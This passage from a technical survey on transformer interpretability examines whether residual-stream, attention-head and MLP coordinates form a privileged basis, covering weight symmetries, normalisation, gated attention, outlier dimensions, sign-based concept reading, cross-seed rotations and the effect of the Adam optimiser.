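Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, proves that multiplying an attention head's value matrix by any invertible $S$ and its output matrix by $S^{-1}$ leaves the head's output unchanged. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes from this that only the product of the two matrices is identifiable, not individual value directions.

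Suppose a head with two coordinates puts a weight of 0.75 on "France" and 0.25 on "capital", and $S$ adds the second coordinate to the first.

| | Original model | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Value vector of "France" | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Value vector of "capital" | (0, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Head output | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
| One row of the output matrix | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| What that row adds to the stream | 7 | 7 |
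| The same, with the first coordinate zeroed | 1 | −1 |

In the original model, the first coordinate responds only to "France". After mixing, it responds equally to both words. In a study of polysemanticity, it would count as selective in one model and mixed in the other, although the two models behave identically on every input. Ablation does not resolve this, because zeroing the first coordinate also has a different effect in each model.

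The mixing has to stay within a head because each head has its own attention weights. If some of the first head's values moved into the second head, they would get the second head's weights. Only whole heads can be swapped. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that the only other freedom in standard attention is a similar one in the queries and keys. The proof assumes that the weight matrices have full rank and that the heads' attention patterns can vary enough. In GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the permitted changes preserved the outputs to machine precision, and other changes caused large errors. So a head is a definite unit, as an MLP neuron is, but its individual coordinates are not.

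Llama uses grouped-query attention, in which heads share keys and values, and this narrows the freedom. As *GaugeQuant* notes, the four heads that share a value matrix must all use the same $S$. This cuts the number of free parameters in $S$ from 524,288 per layer (32 × 128²) to 131,072 (8 × 128²). The shared $S$ can still be any invertible matrix, so it can still mix any coordinate with the others. However, sharing makes coordinates comparable within a group. The fifth coordinate of each of the four heads comes from the same row of the same value matrix, and this remains true under every permitted change.

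### Queries and keys

A head scores each earlier token by the dot product of a query and a key. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and every key by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ (the inverse, transposed) leaves all the scores unchanged, so plain attention has the same freedom in its queries and keys as in its values.

Most current models narrow it with rotary position encoding (RoPE). RoPE groups a head's query and key coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score then depends on the distance τ between the two tokens, through $q^\top R(\tau)k$. Suppose we multiply queries by $\Lambda$ and keys by $\Lambda'$. Yao and colleagues show that the scores survive only if

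$$\Lambda^\top R(\tau)\,\Lambda' = R(\tau) \quad \text{for every distance } \tau$$

At distance zero, $R$ is the identity, so $\Lambda'$ must be $\Lambda^{-\top}$ as before. Substituting this into the condition gives $R(\tau)\Lambda^{-\top} = \Lambda^{-\top}R(\tau)$, so mixing and rotating must give the same result in either order. Because the pairs rotate at different rates, a matrix that mixed two pairs would violate this condition at some distance. $\Lambda$ can therefore only rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a head with 128 coordinates, that leaves 128 free parameters instead of 16,384.

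Under RoPE, then, a pair of query or key coordinates is a definite unit, but a single coordinate still isn't. RoPE doesn't act on the values, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) finds that their basis can still be changed freely. RoPE therefore gives the head outputs no privileged basis.

These symmetries can matter in practice. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys based on their cosine similarity to one another. Rescaling the pairs changes the cosines but not the attention scores, so KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function.

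### The residual stream

Every component reads the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues stated in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream has no privileged basis and that rotating all the matrices around it would not change the model's behaviour. The main complication is the normalisation step before each read. Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size (ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

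$$N(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2/d + \varepsilon}}$$

A rotation $Q$ doesn't change the length of a vector, so $N(Qh) = Q\,N(h)$. For example, (3, 4) and its rotated version (5, 0) both have a root-mean-square size of 3.54. They become (0.85, 1.13) and (1.41, 0), and the second is still the first one rotated. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the full recipe: multiply the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$, and replace every matrix $W$ that reads from it with $WQ^\top$. Each reader then computes

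$$WQ^\top N(Qh) = WQ^\top Q\,N(h) = W N(h)$$

RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and unequal gains make the result depend on the choice of coordinates. But a matrix always follows, and multiplying its columns by the gains has the same effect as multiplying the coordinates. Once the gains have been moved into the matrix, which researchers call folding, RMSNorm has no preferred directions.

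Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this by applying a random rotation to all the trained weights of a 200-million-parameter model whose RMSNorm had a single gain for all coordinates. The change in loss was tiny against a baseline of about 3.02, and much smaller than the differences between training runs with different random seeds. Their theoretical account also says that any full-rank matrix could replace the rotation. That would be true without normalisation, but stretching one coordinate lengthens the vector, so RMSNorm would shrink all the others.

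The whole stream has to rotate together because each layer adds its output to it. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method that uses this symmetry to compress models, needs an additional matrix on the residual path wherever the rotation changes. Coordinate 7 after layer 3 and coordinate 7 after layer 30 therefore belong to the same basis. If they respond to similar texts, that may be because the stream carries its contents forward, not because coordinate 7 is special. Attention and MLP outputs share this basis too, because the model adds them directly to the stream. In a model with this kind of normalisation, the units in *CSP-Atlas* would therefore have the same status as residual coordinates, not MLP neurons.

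GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same length, but subtracting the average gives (−0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, −2.5), which have different lengths. A rotation is harmless only if it keeps the all-equal direction in place or reverses it. In a stream with 768 coordinates, this still allows every rotation of the other 767 dimensions, which is enough to mix any coordinate with the rest. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how SliceGPT removes this restriction by building the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

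A different kind of normalisation does privilege the stored coordinates. Some models, including Gemma 2, also normalise the output of each attention and MLP block before adding it to the stream. The gains then come after the block's last matrix, with no later matrix in the block to absorb them, so *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* concludes that the rotation changes the function. If the gains all differ, only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs preserve the function. If the gains are nearly equal, a rotation changes very little. Results on residual coordinates in Gemma 2 may therefore not apply to Llama.

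The freedom in Llama 3.1 8B varies widely from place to place:

| Place | Free parameters | What can mix |
|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | 14,336 per layer (one scale per neuron) | nothing |
| Queries and keys | 1,024 per layer | the two coordinates in a pair |
| Head outputs | 131,072 per layer | all 128 coordinates of a head |
| Residual stream, attention outputs, MLP outputs | 8,386,560 for the whole model | all 4,096 coordinates |

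We can stretch head outputs but not the stream, and this also affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If we rotate the stream and an SAE's weights together, the SAE's features and reconstruction error stay the same. Doubling one coordinate of a head's output, however, makes errors on that coordinate count four times as much in the SAE's training, so two models with identical behaviour could yield different features. Training the SAE on each head's contribution to the stream, $W_O z$, would avoid this, because $S$ cancels out in that product.

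### Gated attention

Some recent models put something between the value and output matrices. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each coordinate of a head output by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's normalised stream $x$:

$$z' = \sigma(W_\theta\,x)\odot z$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function. As in a gated MLP, the product is taken entry by entry, so rotating the head output before gating and rotating it back afterward can change the result. For example, if the head output is (3, 4) and the gates are 0.9 and 0.1, the result is (2.7, 0.4). If we first rotate the head output to (5, 0), the gates reduce it to (4.5, 0), and rotating back gives (2.7, 3.6). For the results to agree whatever the gates are, $S$ can only rescale each coordinate or reorder the coordinates along with their gates.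 The scale can be negative, so the sign of each coordinate is arbitrary. Exactly the same changes are possible for the neurons in a Llama MLP.

The argument therefore predicts that gated head coordinates could become neuron-like. It would make sense to ask what one of them responds to, and single coordinates might detect concepts better than random directions within the same head, as Gurnee and colleagues found for MLP neurons. Qiu and colleagues also tried several alternatives, all in a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens. (Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The last column is derived from the equations above.)

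| Added between value and output matrices | Perplexity | Mixing still possible within a head |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.026 | any invertible matrix |
| A learned constant for each coordinate | 5.917 | any invertible matrix |
| RMSNorm on each head output | 5.847 | any rotation |
| A gate for each coordinate of the value vectors | 5.820 | none |
| One gate for each head | 5.792 | any invertible matrix |
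| A gate for each coordinate of the head output | 5.761 | none |

The RMSNorm row shows that a nonlinearity creates a privileged basis only if it treats the coordinates separately. Comparing the models in the last two rows would be a good experiment, because they perform almost equally well but only one has a privileged basis in its head outputs. If single coordinates were much more selective in that model, the gate would be the likely cause. The gate values in the last row averaged only 0.116, with many close to zero, so most coordinates are nearly shut off on most tokens. That resembles the sparse activity of MLP neurons, but a coordinate that is rarely active can still respond to unrelated things.

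Nobody appears to have published this comparison as of December 2026, although new models use such gates. *Motif 3* (2026), for instance, describes a language model with a separate gate for every element of its head outputs. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) analyses five places for a gate, but its subject is attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of their content.

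In the closest experiment, *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) broke the symmetry of queries and keys by adding to the queries a bias that points, on average, in a fixed direction. The trained models used this direction. Punctuation was unusually common among the tokens most aligned with it, though much less so in one run where the change hurt performance on logic puzzles. This suggests that training can attach meaning to a direction once the architecture singles it out, but it does not show that the same would happen to dozens of gated coordinates in every head.

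### From symmetry to meaning

A symmetry of the function may not be a symmetry of training. The learned constants in the table are a possible example. Multiplying a coordinate by a constant has the same effect as rescaling a column of the output matrix, so the original model could already compute anything the model with constants can. The multiplication is also linear, so it doesn't add the nonlinearity to which Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement. If the improvement is more than noise, it must come from the way training adjusts the weights. Training can similarly favour the stored coordinates. Elhage and colleagues found that it does so in the residual stream, and the optimiser is the most likely cause.

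Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, so whatever its coordinates respond to is a fact about the model people use. If a residual coordinate detects French in that model, a researcher can use it there. But the architecture gives no reason to expect such a coordinate in another model, so a more general claim needs evidence from several training runs.

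A privileged basis also does not guarantee that each unit has one meaning. Elhage and colleagues note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that features often fail to align with the basis even where there is one. MLP neurons have a privileged basis in every model discussed so far, yet many of these neurons respond to unrelated phrases.

The symmetries do provide a baseline for the measurements. If training didn't favor the stored basis, each feature would slightly affect nearly every coordinate, as in the earlier example with 10,000 features, and the stored coordinates would detect concepts no better than random directions do. We should therefore expect mixed responses in a residual coordinate by default. A coordinate that detects a concept clearly better than random directions do is more informative, because in a model like Llama only training could have caused the difference.

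## What individual coordinates of the residual stream respond to

Researchers studying individual coordinates of the residual stream have found a few with a clear function and many that each carry a little information about many things. An arbitrary basis would also produce the second result, so it matters whether anyone has compared the stored coordinates with rotated ones.

### Coordinates treated as neurons

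Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict linguistic properties from a model's vectors and ranked the coordinates by how much the classifiers relied on them. A high rank shows that a coordinate helps predict a property, but not that it responds to that property alone.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a coordinate can easily seem to have a single meaning. The sentences that activated it most could share one obvious theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. They found the same illusion in linear combinations of coordinates, so a convincing list of top sentences does not show that a stored coordinate is special. BERT normalises the stream after each addition, with a separate gain for every coordinate, so its architecture privileges the stored coordinates in a way that Llama's does not.

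In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) study the whole range of a coordinate's values. They also call residual coordinates neurons. They ran Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-2 and two BERT models on labelled texts such as film reviews and news articles. For each class of text, they picked the 30 per cent of coordinates with the highest activations. In GPT-2, the coordinates picked for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60 per cent.

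Two random sets of that size would overlap by only about 30 per cent. But a coordinate that is large on all text would appear on both lists without responding to either sentiment, so the overlap is weak evidence of polysemanticity.

Haider and colleagues then plotted each coordinate's values separately for each class. The values formed roughly bell-shaped curves, and for the highest-ranked coordinates the curves had different centres. Among technology news articles, one Llama coordinate took middling values on those about microprocessors and higher values on those that mixed technology with business, such as one on Wi-Fi subscription plans. One of its lower values came from an article about genes and marathon running. The researchers therefore assign each concept a range of values, $\mu \pm \tau\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation on that class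 and $\tau$ sets the width. Intervening only when a value fell inside the range damaged other concepts less than masking the whole coordinate did, by up to 25 percentage points overall and 14 in Llama.

This helps limit side effects, but it does not require the coordinate to be a natural unit. If two classes of text have different average vectors, their averages differ along almost every direction, so each class will have its own range along almost any direction we choose. These ranges can also overlap heavily. Suppose technology articles average 1 on some coordinate and business articles average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The range from 0 to 2 contains 68 per cent of the technology articles, but also 48 per cent of the business articles.

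### Kurtosis

The shape of those curves is informative in itself. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, extreme values, and excess kurtosis subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution scores zero:

$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

Excess kurtosis is high for units that respond strongly to a few things and not to the rest, and near zero for sums of many small, unrelated contributions. For example, a unit that is zero on 98 tokens out of 100, +10 on one and −10 on the other has a variance of 2 and an average fourth power of 200, so its excess kurtosis is 200/4 − 3 = 47. A unit that is +1.41 half the time and −1.41 the other half has the same variance but an excess kurtosis of −2.

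Haider and colleagues report an average kurtosis between 3.16 and 3.99 for Llama's coordinates, depending on the dataset. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so most coordinates look like sums of many small contributions. The figures measure variation within a class, so they would not reveal a coordinate that is high throughout one class and low in the others. They are also averages over thousands of coordinates, which can hide a few exceptions.

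One can also calculate kurtosis across the coordinates of a single vector, which is better at finding such exceptions. Suppose one coordinate of a 4,096-coordinate vector is 50 and the others are +1 or −1. The excess kurtosis is almost 590. A random rotation would spread the 50 over all the coordinates and bring the excess kurtosis close to zero. High kurtosis across coordinates is therefore a sign that something has favoured the stored basis. In real models, a few coordinates stand out in this way.

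### Outlier dimensions

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied such coordinates in the last layer of eight models. They ran 50,000 Wikipedia passages through each model and counted an activation as extreme if its absolute value was in the top 1 per cent for the layer. They called a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median activation was extreme, which means it is unusually large on at least half of inputs. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions among its several thousand coordinates.

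Outlier dimensions differ from massive activations, which can be a thousand times the average size but occur only at particular positions or on particular tokens, such as punctuation, and mostly in the middle layers.

To find out what the outlier dimensions do, Macocco and colleagues set them to zero and counted how often the model still predicted the right next token. The results for five of the models show how much their importance varies:

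| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Distinct tokens predicted, full model | Distinct tokens predicted without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |

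Zeroing as many random coordinates as there were outlier dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Without its outlier dimensions, Llama predicted a wider variety of tokens and was right less often. When the researchers kept only Pythia's 36 outlier dimensions, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

At the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by its unembedding matrix, which has a row of weights for each token. A token's score is the sum, over all coordinates, of the activation times the token's weight, so the score can be split into a part from the outlier dimensions and a part from the rest. When Pythia predicted a very common token, its 36 outlier dimensions contributed about as much to the score as the other 5,084 coordinates together. When it predicted "States", the outlier dimensions still favoured "the", but the other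 coordinates outweighed them. The outlier dimensions therefore act like a nearly constant bias towards common words, which the rest of the vector overrides when a different word fits the context better.

Five of the eight models follow this pattern. In Gemma and OPT, the outlier dimensions contribute almost nothing to the scores of the tokens they favour. In StableLM 12B, removing the outlier dimensions cut accuracy sharply but made the predictions less varied rather than more. Macocco and colleagues also note that *Outlier dimensions that disrupt transformers are driven by frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite effect in BERT, which tended to predict more common words after its extreme dimensions were removed.

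These outlier dimensions are the clearest cases of single residual coordinates with a describable function, and they are further evidence that training favours the stored basis. But they raise explanation coverage very little, since Llama's 12 outlier dimensions are 0.3 per cent of its 4,096 coordinates. They don't raise concept coverage much either, because a coordinate that is large on most text doesn't pick out a concept in the input.

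The label "outlier" depends partly on how the model stores its weights. Folding the gains of the final normalisation into the unembedding matrix would leave every prediction unchanged, but it could change which coordinates pass the threshold. In Pythia, 16 of the 36 outlier dimensions have unusually large gains. Folding would not change the effect of zeroing a coordinate, so the ablation results are firmer evidence than the counts of outlier dimensions.

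### Reading concepts from signs

*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026) makes a much stronger claim about ordinary coordinates, that the stored basis is already a good basis for reading features. In this account, the sign of each coordinate carries the content, its size carries the strength, and a feature is a set of coordinates with a consistent pattern of signs. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) is a revised version with more experiments.

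The method starts by running every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and recording whether each coordinate is positive or negative. Nalagatla chose 175 categories, such as animals, emotions, numbers and code constructs, with 50 example tokens for each. The score of coordinate $d$ for a category is

$$\mathrm{AUC}_d = \frac{1 + \lvert p_d^{+} - p_d^{-}\rvert}{2}$$

where $p_d^{+}$ is the share of the category's tokens on which the coordinate is positive, and $p_d^{-}$ is the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. If a coordinate is positive on 90 per cent of animal words and 16 per cent of other tokens, it scores 0.87. All coordinates that score at least 0.75 then vote on each token, and the combined score measures how well the share of matching signs separates the category from everything else.

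| Model | Best single coordinate, first version | Best single coordinate, revised | Combined vote, first version | Combined vote, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.772 | 0.877 | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.801 | 0.874 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.792 | 0.871 | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.854 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

The figures are averages over the categories. The main change between versions was adding the usual beginning-of-sequence marker before each token. In Gemma, omitting the marker reduced the number of categories with a coordinate above 0.75 from 175 to 137, so the single-coordinate results are quite sensitive to the set-up.

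The best of several thousand coordinates will score above 0.5 by luck, so Nalagatla and colleagues repeated the search with random sets of 50 tokens and found that 95 per cent of those sets scored below about 0.65. Real categories scored clearly higher. In untrained models the best coordinates averaged only 0.60 to 0.68, so the signal comes from training. The patterns also hold in running text, with combined scores of 0.82 to 0.96. In Qwen 3.5, the word "train" matched 93 per cent of the vehicle pattern when it meant a vehicle and 45 per cent when it meant teaching a network.

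But a coordinate can score 0.87 and still respond mostly to tokens outside the category. Suppose a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens contains 1,000 animal words. The coordinate in the example above would be positive on 900 of them and on about 39,500 other tokens, so only about 2 per cent of its positive responses would be to animals. Coordinates this unselective do not support Nalagatla's suggestion that polysemanticity may be confined to the inside of MLP layers, while residual coordinates are highly specific.

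The revised version's catalogue is stronger evidence that each coordinate belongs to many concepts. An automatic search grouped tokens whose residual-stream coordinates in Gemma had similar signs, and it found 422,645 concepts with a median of 44 coordinates each. If the mean is close to the median, each of the model's 2,560 coordinates belongs to more than 7,000 concepts on average. The number of concepts depends on how readily the search merges similar groups, but even with a hundredth as many, each coordinate would belong to dozens.

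The method gives similar results elsewhere in the model. In the revised version, the best single coordinates averaged 0.85 to 0.89 for keys, 0.84 to 0.90 for values and 0.85 to 0.93 for MLP activations. In a separate comparison under matched conditions, MLP neurons scored 0.79 to 0.86 and residual coordinates scored 0.77 to 0.84. The neurons scored slightly higher in three of four models, but there are 3.5 to 5 times as many of them, which gives the search more chances to find a good one.

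This similarity could mean that concepts line up with the stored coordinates everywhere, or that the method works about equally well in any basis. Two results give reason to suspect the second. Attention values score as well as residual coordinates, even though the architecture lets the values' coordinates mix freely within a head. Gemma 3's residual coordinates also have no consistent advantage over those of the other models, although its extra normalisation, like Gemma 2's, should privilege them.

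Nalagatla also tested whether the model uses the signs of coordinates by flipping the signs of one concept's coordinates near the end of a forward pass. This usually lowered the scores of the concept's tokens by 5 to 24 points, far more than flipping the same number of random coordinates did. But the effect appeared only once 200 to 500 coordinates were flipped, and flipping a single coordinate had no measurable effect. The experiment therefore supports a causal role for large patterns, not for individual coordinates. The flips also worked only near the output. In Qwen3 32B, they had an effect after layer 60 but not after layer 48. Nalagatla suggests that the intervening layers rebuild the pattern from earlier context.

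A coordinate's role also changes with depth. The sets of coordinates for the same category in non-adjacent layers overlapped no more than expected by chance. Although the stream uses the same basis at every layer, "coordinate 847 means animal" could be a reasonable summary of one layer and wrong for another.

### What a rotation would change

Neither version repeats the measurements after a random rotation. The controls use random token sets, untrained models and shuffled signs, which cannot show whether the stored coordinates are better than others.

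Suppose a vector has 2,500 coordinates. On ordinary tokens each one varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Tokens in some category have the same variation, but their average is shifted by a vector of length 10, spread evenly over the coordinates. Each coordinate then shifts by only

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{2500}} = 0.2$$

An ordinary token is positive on a given coordinate half the time, and a category token matches the expected sign 57.9 per cent of the time. By the formula above, the AUC of a single coordinate is (1 + 0.079)/2, or 0.54, so one coordinate is nearly useless for telling category tokens from ordinary ones.

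An ordinary token matches the category's pattern on 1,250 coordinates on average, with a standard deviation of 25. A category token matches on about 1,448. The gap is about 198 coordinates, or 8 standard deviations, so counting matches separates category tokens from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The same is true in each of the infinitely many bases that spread the shift evenly. In a randomly chosen basis the shift is less even, but the gap is still more than 6 standard deviations. A combined score near 1 is therefore not evidence that the stored coordinates are special.

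The same reasoning applies to several of the supporting results:

- **Predictions from signs alone.** Replacing every coordinate of the final vector with +1 or −1 kept the model's first choice among the top five in 56 to 94 per cent of cases. But if a vector's coordinates are normally distributed, its signs alone give a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the original, in any basis. Using only the 800 largest of 2,560 coordinates raises the similarity to 0.86. That would explain why the 800 largest coordinates gave better predictions than all of them in Qwen 3.5 and Gemma.
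- **Similar tokens have similar signs.** In a random basis, two vectors at an angle of θ degrees disagree on about θ/180 of their signs. Tokens with similar signs are therefore mostly tokens whose vectors point in similar directions, and the automatic search for concepts could work in a rotated basis too.
- **Trained classifiers agree with the votes.** The weights of a linear classifier mostly had the same signs as the voting pattern, which Nalagatla takes as evidence that the classifier learned no rotation. When the variation is similar in all directions, however, the best linear classifier gives each coordinate a weight proportional to its shift. The signs then agree in every basis.

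The best single coordinate is a more informative measure. In a random basis, the largest of 2,500 shifts is about 3.6 times the typical one. If the total shift were 10 standard deviations long, the best coordinate would score about 0.63, well below the observed 0.77 to 0.88. A random basis could reach 0.87 only if the shift were about 31 standard deviations long and the coordinate's zero point fell midway between the two groups. So the single-coordinate scores may well reflect some alignment with the stored basis. But the calculation assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, and real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Repeating the search on rotated copies of the saved vectors would test for alignment, and the rotation takes one matrix multiplication per model.

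### Separately trained models

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine versions of Pythia 70M that differ only in their random starting points and training order, and found no one-to-one match between the 512 coordinates of their residual streams. If training gave each coordinate its own meaning, two models trained separately on the same data might learn the same meanings in a different order. Coordinate 12 in one model would then correspond to, for example, coordinate 305 in the other.

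McCann ran the same texts through two models, subtracted each coordinate's average, and found the rotation that best maps one model's activations $A_2$ onto the other's, $A_1$:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \lVert A_2 O - A_1 \rVert_F$$

A sparse autoencoder trained on one model's residual stream mostly failed to reconstruct another's, often doing worse than a constant guess. With the fitted rotation applied, it recovered 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. The two streams evidently hold much of the same information in different coordinates.

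McCann concludes that $R$ looks like a rotation drawn uniformly at random. The distance between $R$ and the identity matrix, which leaves every coordinate in place, averaged 31.99, compared with about 32 expected for a random rotation. The eigenvalues of $R$, which give the angles by which it turns the space, also matched those of random rotations, with a gap of 0.0027 between the two distributions.

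Neither statistic can rule out a mere reordering of the coordinates. For a matrix of width $d$, the squared distance from the identity is

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. A random reordering leaves one coordinate in place on average, so its trace is about 1 and its distance is $\sqrt{1022}$, or 31.97. A random rotation has a trace near zero and a distance near 32.00. The observed distances mostly fell between 31.94 and 32.03, a range that includes both.

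The eigenvalues are nearly as uninformative. A reordering that moves three coordinates in a cycle has eigenvalues at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and longer cycles space them more closely around the circle. A random reordering of 512 coordinates usually includes some very long cycles, so its eigenvalues are spread almost evenly, like those of a random rotation. The main difference is that about seven of them lie at exactly zero degrees. That changes the distribution by about 1 per cent at most, which is below the usual threshold for a significant difference, about 2 per cent with McCann's sample sizes.

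The statistic that does separate the two is the distance from $R$ to the nearest reordering, which McCann also reports:

| Statistic | Random rotation | Random reordering | Pythia 70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the identity | 32.00 | 31.97 | 31.99 |
| Eigenvalues | evenly spread | almost evenly spread | evenly spread |
| Distance from the nearest reordering | just under 30 | 0 | 29.6 |

A reordering would have scored about 22.6 on the last row even if half the coordinates had also changed sign, so the observed 29.6 means that not every coordinate has a counterpart. A few coordinates could still have counterparts, since five perfect matches among the 512 would lower the figure by only about 0.15. The largest entry in each row of $R$ would be a better guide, because it is typically about 0.14 for a random rotation and would be close to 1 for a matched coordinate.

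The method would also miss some kinds of match. Subtracting each coordinate's average removes the constant part of an outlier dimension, the part that favours common words. Where the activations hardly vary, noise determines the fit, so part of $R$ could look random however the models are actually related.

Coordinates are more stable within a single training run. Between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of one Pythia model, the distance from the identity was 16.81. By the trace formula, this gives an average diagonal entry of 0.72, so most coordinates still corresponded largely to themselves. A list of what each coordinate responds to could therefore remain partly valid as a model trains, but be of little use for a copy trained from a different starting point.

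McCann's result counts against the idea that training produces the same features each time and gives each feature its own coordinate. If training did this, the map between two models would be close to a reordering of coordinates, possibly with some signs flipped. The result does not directly refute the claim about signs, because the nine models are far smaller than those Nalagatla tested, and a coordinate could respond selectively in one model without having a counterpart in another.

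## Training experiments that change which coordinates carry meaning

Studying a finished model can reveal that a few of its coordinates stand out, but not why. To find the cause, researchers change one ingredient of training, train the model again and compare. Most of these experiments change the normalisation or the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and measure kurtosis across coordinates, which is high when some coordinates are unusually large. High kurtosis doesn't mean that any of those coordinates stands for one concept. Only the work on weight-sparse models has examined that question closely.

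### Normalisation and numerical precision

In the 200-million-parameter model that Elhage and colleagues studied, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates in a typical layer exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a large batch of text. Kurtosis was far above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Randomly rotating the same vectors brought it to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values depended on the basis in which the vectors were stored.

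LayerNorm was one possible cause of the extreme values. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain and therefore treats all directions alike, but the extreme values remained and the tails were, if anything, heavier.

Another possible cause was numerical precision. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses part of the small one. A model might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one at each point. Both learned as well as the ordinary model, so a transformer does not need its features to line up with the coordinates.

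In both models, the kurtosis of the stream itself was almost exactly 3. But the vectors that the layers received after the rotation were as heavy-tailed as in an ordinary model when the layers shared one rotation, and only slightly heavy-tailed when they had separate rotations. The outliers therefore seem to form in the basis of the layers' weights, and mainly when many layers share that basis. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, was the strongest remaining operation that depends on the basis. Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam only provisionally, because they had not trained a model without it.

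### Why Adam depends on the basis

Plain gradient descent moves the weights θ against their gradient $g$, by an amount that the learning rate η sets. If we rotate the weights by $Q$, the gradient rotates with them, and so does the step:

$$Q\theta - \eta\,Qg = Q(\theta - \eta g)$$

If the architecture and the random starting weights favour no direction in the residual stream, training is equally likely to produce any rotated version of the final model, so the stored coordinates are no more special than any others.

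Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, $m_i$ of its gradient and $v_i$ of its squared gradient, and divides one by the square root of the other:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

A weight with small gradients therefore moves about as far as a weight with large ones. On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for short averages, $m_i$ equals the gradient and $v_i$ equals its square, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by about η. For example, the earlier rotation turns a gradient of (3, 4) into (5, 0). The steps below are in multiples of η, without the minus sign.

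| | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the stored basis | (3, 4) | (1, 1) |
| Step in the rotated basis | (5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| The rotated step, turned back | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Gradient descent takes the same step either way, but Adam steps in a different direction, so the two Adam runs would diverge and produce different models.

This explains how Adam can favour the stored coordinates, but not why a few of them become enormous. Kaul, Ma and colleagues found in *From Attention to Activation* (2025) that the largest weights in their models were attached to the outlier coordinates, so Adam's updates to those weights must have been unusually large in total. It is still unclear why this happens at those particular coordinates.

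### Training without Adam

The most direct test is to train the same model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), gradient descent on small batches of text. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, excess kurtosis climbs above 100 with Adam but stays near zero with SGD and momentum (a running average of the gradient, which does not depend on the basis). SGD needs about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss.

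Kaul and colleagues compared more optimisers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. They gave the SGD runs eight times as much training as the others.

| Optimiser | Gains in the normalisation | Perplexity | Kurtosis (normal = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one per coordinate | 26.6 | 230 |
| Adam | one in total | 26.6 | 140 |
| RMSProp | one in total | 27.4 | 71 |
| SGD with momentum | one in total | 25.3 | 5.0 |
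| SGD without momentum | one in total | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | one in total | 26.8 | 3.0 |
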